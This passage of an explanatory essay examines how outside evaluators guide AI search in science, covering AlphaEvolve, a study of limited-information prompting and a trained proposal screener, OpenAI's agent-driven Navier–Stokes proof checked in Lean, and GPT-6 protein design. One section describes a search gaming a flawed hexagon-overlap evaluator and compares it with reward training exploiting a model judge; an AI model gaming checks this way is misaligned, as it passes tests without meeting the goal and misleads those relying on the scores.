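3. The system compiles and runs each new version, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The highest-scoring programs that run correctly go into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

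AlphaEvolve keeps programs based on traits such as length and complexity as well as score. If it used only the score, the database could fill up with near-copies of one program.

One suitable problem, from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A candidate program might output a position and an angle for each of the 11. The evaluator checks that none of them overlap and measures the outer hexagon. The language model proposes changes to the program, and its knowledge of code and geometry makes those changes far more likely to help than random edits. Because the evaluator ranks the candidates, the model does not have to judge whether its latest change was an improvement, and nobody has to know the best arrangement.

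An outside test lets small gains compound, because the model can keep only the changes that pass. Suppose one change in a hundred makes a program 1 percent better, and the rest do nothing or make it worse. Testing 10,000 changes would find about 100 improvements, and keeping only those would make the program about 2.7 times as good (1.01^100 ≈ 2.7). Without a test, the model would have to make 100 good changes in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 10^200.

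*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection. The loop has the variation, evaluation and retention that Campbell and Sutton describe, and the language model handles only the variation. The same paper notes that the computing time for evaluation grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. That is manageable when a test takes seconds. When a test takes months of laboratory work, it makes more sense to propose better candidates and test fewer of them.

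### Proposing with less information

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, tried both. They studied AI scientists, systems that generate a research idea, turn it into code and test the result. They hypothesized that a model told everything about a task will settle on familiar approaches, so they gave it less information while it was looking for ideas.

They scored creativity with Simonton's formula, (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and measured its three factors in different ways.

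- For originality, a language model grouped the proposals that expressed the same idea. If n proposals include g that share an idea, each of the g scores 1 − log g / log n. Among 112 proposals, an idea that appears once scores 1, and an idea that appears ten times scores 0.51. This measures how rarely the model produces an idea, not whether the idea is in the literature.
- For usefulness, the task's evaluator ran the code. The score is the improvement over a baseline, divided by the largest improvement that any proposal achieved on that task.
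- For non-obviousness, a language model read the task and the idea and estimated how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work.

Suppose ten of 112 proposals share an idea, the code achieves 70 percent of the best improvement, and the judge sets v at 0.3. The creativity score is 0.51 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.25. Only the usefulness score comes from an outside test.

Five models from Chinese developers (two DeepSeek, two GLM and one Kimi) worked on 12 tasks: four in cell biology, two in planning spacecraft trajectories, four in machine learning and two in predicting brain activity. Claude Opus 5 wrote summaries of each task at different levels of detail. The researchers measured how much a summary revealed by how much easier it made the full description for a language model to predict. They collected 112 proposals for each combination of model, task and level of detail. Detail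 was limited only during the search for an idea, and the model that wrote the code saw the full description.

The table compares the limited version with the same prompt plus the full description, and with three other prompts for original ideas. The creativity and usefulness columns average the top 1 percent of proposals, and the other columns average all proposals.

| Prompt | Creativity (top 1%) | Usefulness (top 1%) | Originality | Non-obviousness |
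|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
| Same prompt, full information | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |
| Draw an analogy | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.914 | 0.492 |
| Search other fields | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.871 | 0.263 |
| No field specified | 0.117 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.104 |

The gain in non-obviousness, from 0.609 to 0.713, is firm because the two scores differ by about five standard errors. The evidence on the best proposals is weaker. The creativity figures cover the top one percent of 112 proposals, which is about one proposal per model and task. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, and the gap between 0.530 and 0.462 is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the difference. Comparing the scores task by task might be more decisive, because both figures cover the same models and tasks.

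Xu and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to check the language models' judgments. The researchers agreed 84 percent of the time when the model had put two proposals in the same group, but only 73 percent of the time when it had separated them. The model therefore probably counted some repeated ideas as different, which would make the originality scores too high. The researchers' ratings of non-obviousness correlated at 0.56 with the model's. They rated the limited-information proposals 3.64 out of 5 on average and the proposals from the analogy prompt 2.97, without knowing which prompt had produced which proposal.

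### Learning from earlier tests

Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to screen proposals before the expensive test. Its training data were 40,733 proposals on the same 12 tasks, with their results. They paired each proposal from the top 5 percent with others from the rest, and for each pair they minimised

log(1 + e^−(score of the better proposal − score of the other))

This loss is small when the better proposal gets a clearly higher score. The screener learns only to keep the best proposals out of the half it discards, not to predict exact results.

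On 5,783 other proposals, the screener discarded the lower half of its ranking and kept 79 percent of the top 5 percent by creativity and 82 percent of the top 5 percent by usefulness. A random discard would have kept 50 percent of each. For a laboratory with 1,000 proposals, the screener would save 500 tests and lose about nine of the 50 most useful proposals. The remaining proposals would still need testing, because only about 8 percent of them would be in the top group, compared with 5 percent before screening.

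Model judges that hadn't been trained on the results kept fewer of the top proposals than the screener, whether they scored proposals singly, picked out the weak ones in a group, ranked lists, or compared pairs in a tournament. Showing a judge four similar past proposals with their results did not significantly improve its performance. A model trained to predict each proposal's exact result beat many of the prompted judges but not the screener.

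In a full search on five of the tasks, an existing AI scientist called SimpleTES reached higher final scores when it used both methods. For ranking genes by how strongly their activity follows a spatial pattern in tissue, its score rose from 0.906 to 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best standard method. The winning program used a technique from chemistry for finding the lowest-energy path between two states of a molecule. The combined system also needed fewer tests to match SimpleTES, but that count leaves out the thousands of earlier results on the same tasks that the screener had learned from.

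### A proof checker at the end of the search

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a system running on an unreleased model proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

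OpenAI's staff chose the problem and directed much of the search. They began on September 1, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents then took roughly 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. The staff found this promising, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

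In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator scores every attempt, whereas in OpenAI's account, the proof checker comes in only after the search. For 88 hours, the agents relied on their own judgment, the code they ran, and direction from staff and Codex to separate promising lines of argument from hopeless ones. This is good evidence that the agents could recognise partial progress on a very hard problem, but the account doesn't show how much each part contributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the search cost several million dollars.

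Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. If the formal statement had left out the condition that the outside force must be smooth, Lean could have correctly accepted a proof that put in an infinite force by hand, even though it proved the wrong statement.

A proof checker also does not measure novelty or quality. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to remove that defect. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge drew on the same method while working with AI models on closely related problems. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but considers it possible, though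 unlikely, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Checking the proof cannot settle whether this happened. A valid proof can also be hard to read. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof from that collaboration "the most horrendous I have ever read".

### Proteins in the laboratory

A laboratory test can check things that no program can yet check reliably, but it is slower and noisier than Lean, and it often measures a substitute for the real goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports such a test from November 2026. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five human proteins involved in disease or immunity, and a partner company, Onava, made the small proteins and measured whether they attached.

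*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs showed evidence of binding, a rate of 10.9 percent. Of these 35, 18 were for one target (IL-17A) and only one was for another (TrkA). If the designs were spread evenly over the targets, the success rates for these two were about 28 and 1.6 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have to test about 26 designs at the overall rate and about 190 at the TrkA rate.

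The 10.9 percent is the rate for GPT-6.2 combined with three specialised programs. GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes, SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates before the laboratory made any of them. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

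The filters matter because the language models are poor at predicting how a protein will fold, and without that skill they have little basis for judging whether their designs will work. When OpenAI's best internal model had to predict a complete protein's structure from its amino acids alone, it scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2 scored 0.93. In this case, the specialised programs and the laboratory did most of the evaluation.

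GPT-6 had much higher success rates when it redesigned the parts of existing antibody fragments that attach to a target. For one target, 128 of 182 versions bound, and for another, 179 of 272 did. The higher rates are partly expected, because the original fragments already worked.

The results of an experiment can also guide the next proposal, as the evaluator does in AlphaEvolve. In an earlier project with Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by robots. Over six rounds, the model proposed experiments on producing proteins more cheaply, the robots ran them, and the model used the data to plan the next round.

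### When checking costs more than proposing

Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The table applies these properties to four of the examples.

| Property | Packing hexagons | Proof written in Lean | Protein that binds a target | Diet that improves health |
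|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good solution | Yes | Yes | Yes, for binding | Partly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Often | No | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Hundreds | Few |
| The result closely tracks quality | Yes | Yes, for correctness | Fairly well, for binding | Weakly |
| Solutions can be ranked | Yes | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, by strength of binding | Yes, but imprecisely |

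Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that people proposed. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, so this record is little evidence about hard-to-check tasks. The law is also difficult to disprove because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and an unsolved task might turn out not to be solvable. A more modest version seems right, which is that accurate checks that are easy to run allow more attempts and more training, and help most when a model already succeeds occasionally or a partial score shows when it is getting closer.

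The speed of a search depends on more than how easily its results can be checked. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and Lean could check a proof of any of them, but the agents solved only Navier–Stokes. Though the comparison is uneven because staff moved agents away from the other problems, it still shows that a search can make different amounts of progress on equally checkable problems.

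Some tasks take longer to check than to attempt. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a few seconds to propose and years to test. If a model proposes 1,000 diets, each trial takes five years, and the funds allow ten trials at a time, testing them all would take 500 years. Written work can have the same problem. A model can produce an essay with 50 factual claims in a minute, but if each claim takes six minutes to check, a reader needs five hours.

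Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests for a program. Xu and colleagues did this with their screener, using tens of thousands of tests to make a quick first check possible. A similar screener for diets would be hard to build because it would need the results of many finished trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that systems like AlphaEvolve can do science only in fields that have evaluators, and that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear ones. A model's unaided judgment would be most useful in those fields.

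### What a passed test leaves open

A test can be accurate and still miss the goal. Suppose the evaluator for the 11 hexagons counts an overlap only when a corner of one hexagon lies inside another. A search could then stack all 11 on the same centre, turning each five degrees more than the last. Every corner is at distance 1 from the centre, just outside the edges of all the other hexagons, so the evaluator finds no overlap. The outer hexagon would need sides of less than 1.16, but in a real packing they must be longer than 3.3, because its area must be at least 11 times that of a small hexagon. A long search is likely to find such a flaw, just as reward training finds the weaknesses of a model judge.

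Writing a good test can take more work than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve on scientific problems. They spent many months finding constraints they hadn't thought to state and working out which scores would guide the system toward valid solutions. Much of what they wanted became clear only after they saw the first results.

The protein test has a different limitation, since a protein that attaches to its target may do nothing useful there. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on binding strength, potency or toxicity. For Navier–Stokes, the official problem allows a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's proof uses one. A mathematician who mainly wants to know what a fluid does without an outside force could accept the proof and still not have an answer. OpenAI's agents settled that version only for fluids without friction.

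A test doesn't show whether its goal was worth setting. Quanta Magazine points out that the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids are made of molecules, which the equations leave out. Mathematicians valued the problem for what it would teach them about the equations, and the Clay Institute put it on its list in 2000. OpenAI then decided to spend several million dollars on it. For the proteins, OpenAI chose binding as the measure. In both cases, people chose the goal and the test, and the model worked within those choices.

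### Is the model then judging itself?

Lin distinguishes a language model from the product around it. With an outside test, the product can evaluate its own proposals even if the model inside it can't. Whether the model is judging its own work depends on how much of the evaluation would remain without the outside test.

Without the outside test, hardly any of the ranking in AlphaEvolve would remain, since the scores come from the evaluator. The model may still use its judgment to decide what to change in a program, but nothing in the loop requires that judgment to be good. In the protein experiment, GPT-6.2 would still have reasons for preferring one shape to another, but about nine in ten of the designs that passed the specialised filters did not bind in the laboratory. The agents in the Navier–Stokes search would lose only the final guarantee. They had already arrived at a correct proof,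 so they did more of their own evaluation than the other two systems, with help from the people directing them.

A model can also learn to judge its own outputs by training on the results of an outside test, as AlphaFold did for its confidence score. The screener from Xu and colleagues also learned from test results, but it is a separate model that judges proposals from five others, so it does not strictly judge itself. In principle, the model that writes the proposals could be trained the same way. Xu and colleagues tested the screener only on new proposals for the 12 tasks it had trained on, so their results don't show whether its judgment would hold up on a new task.
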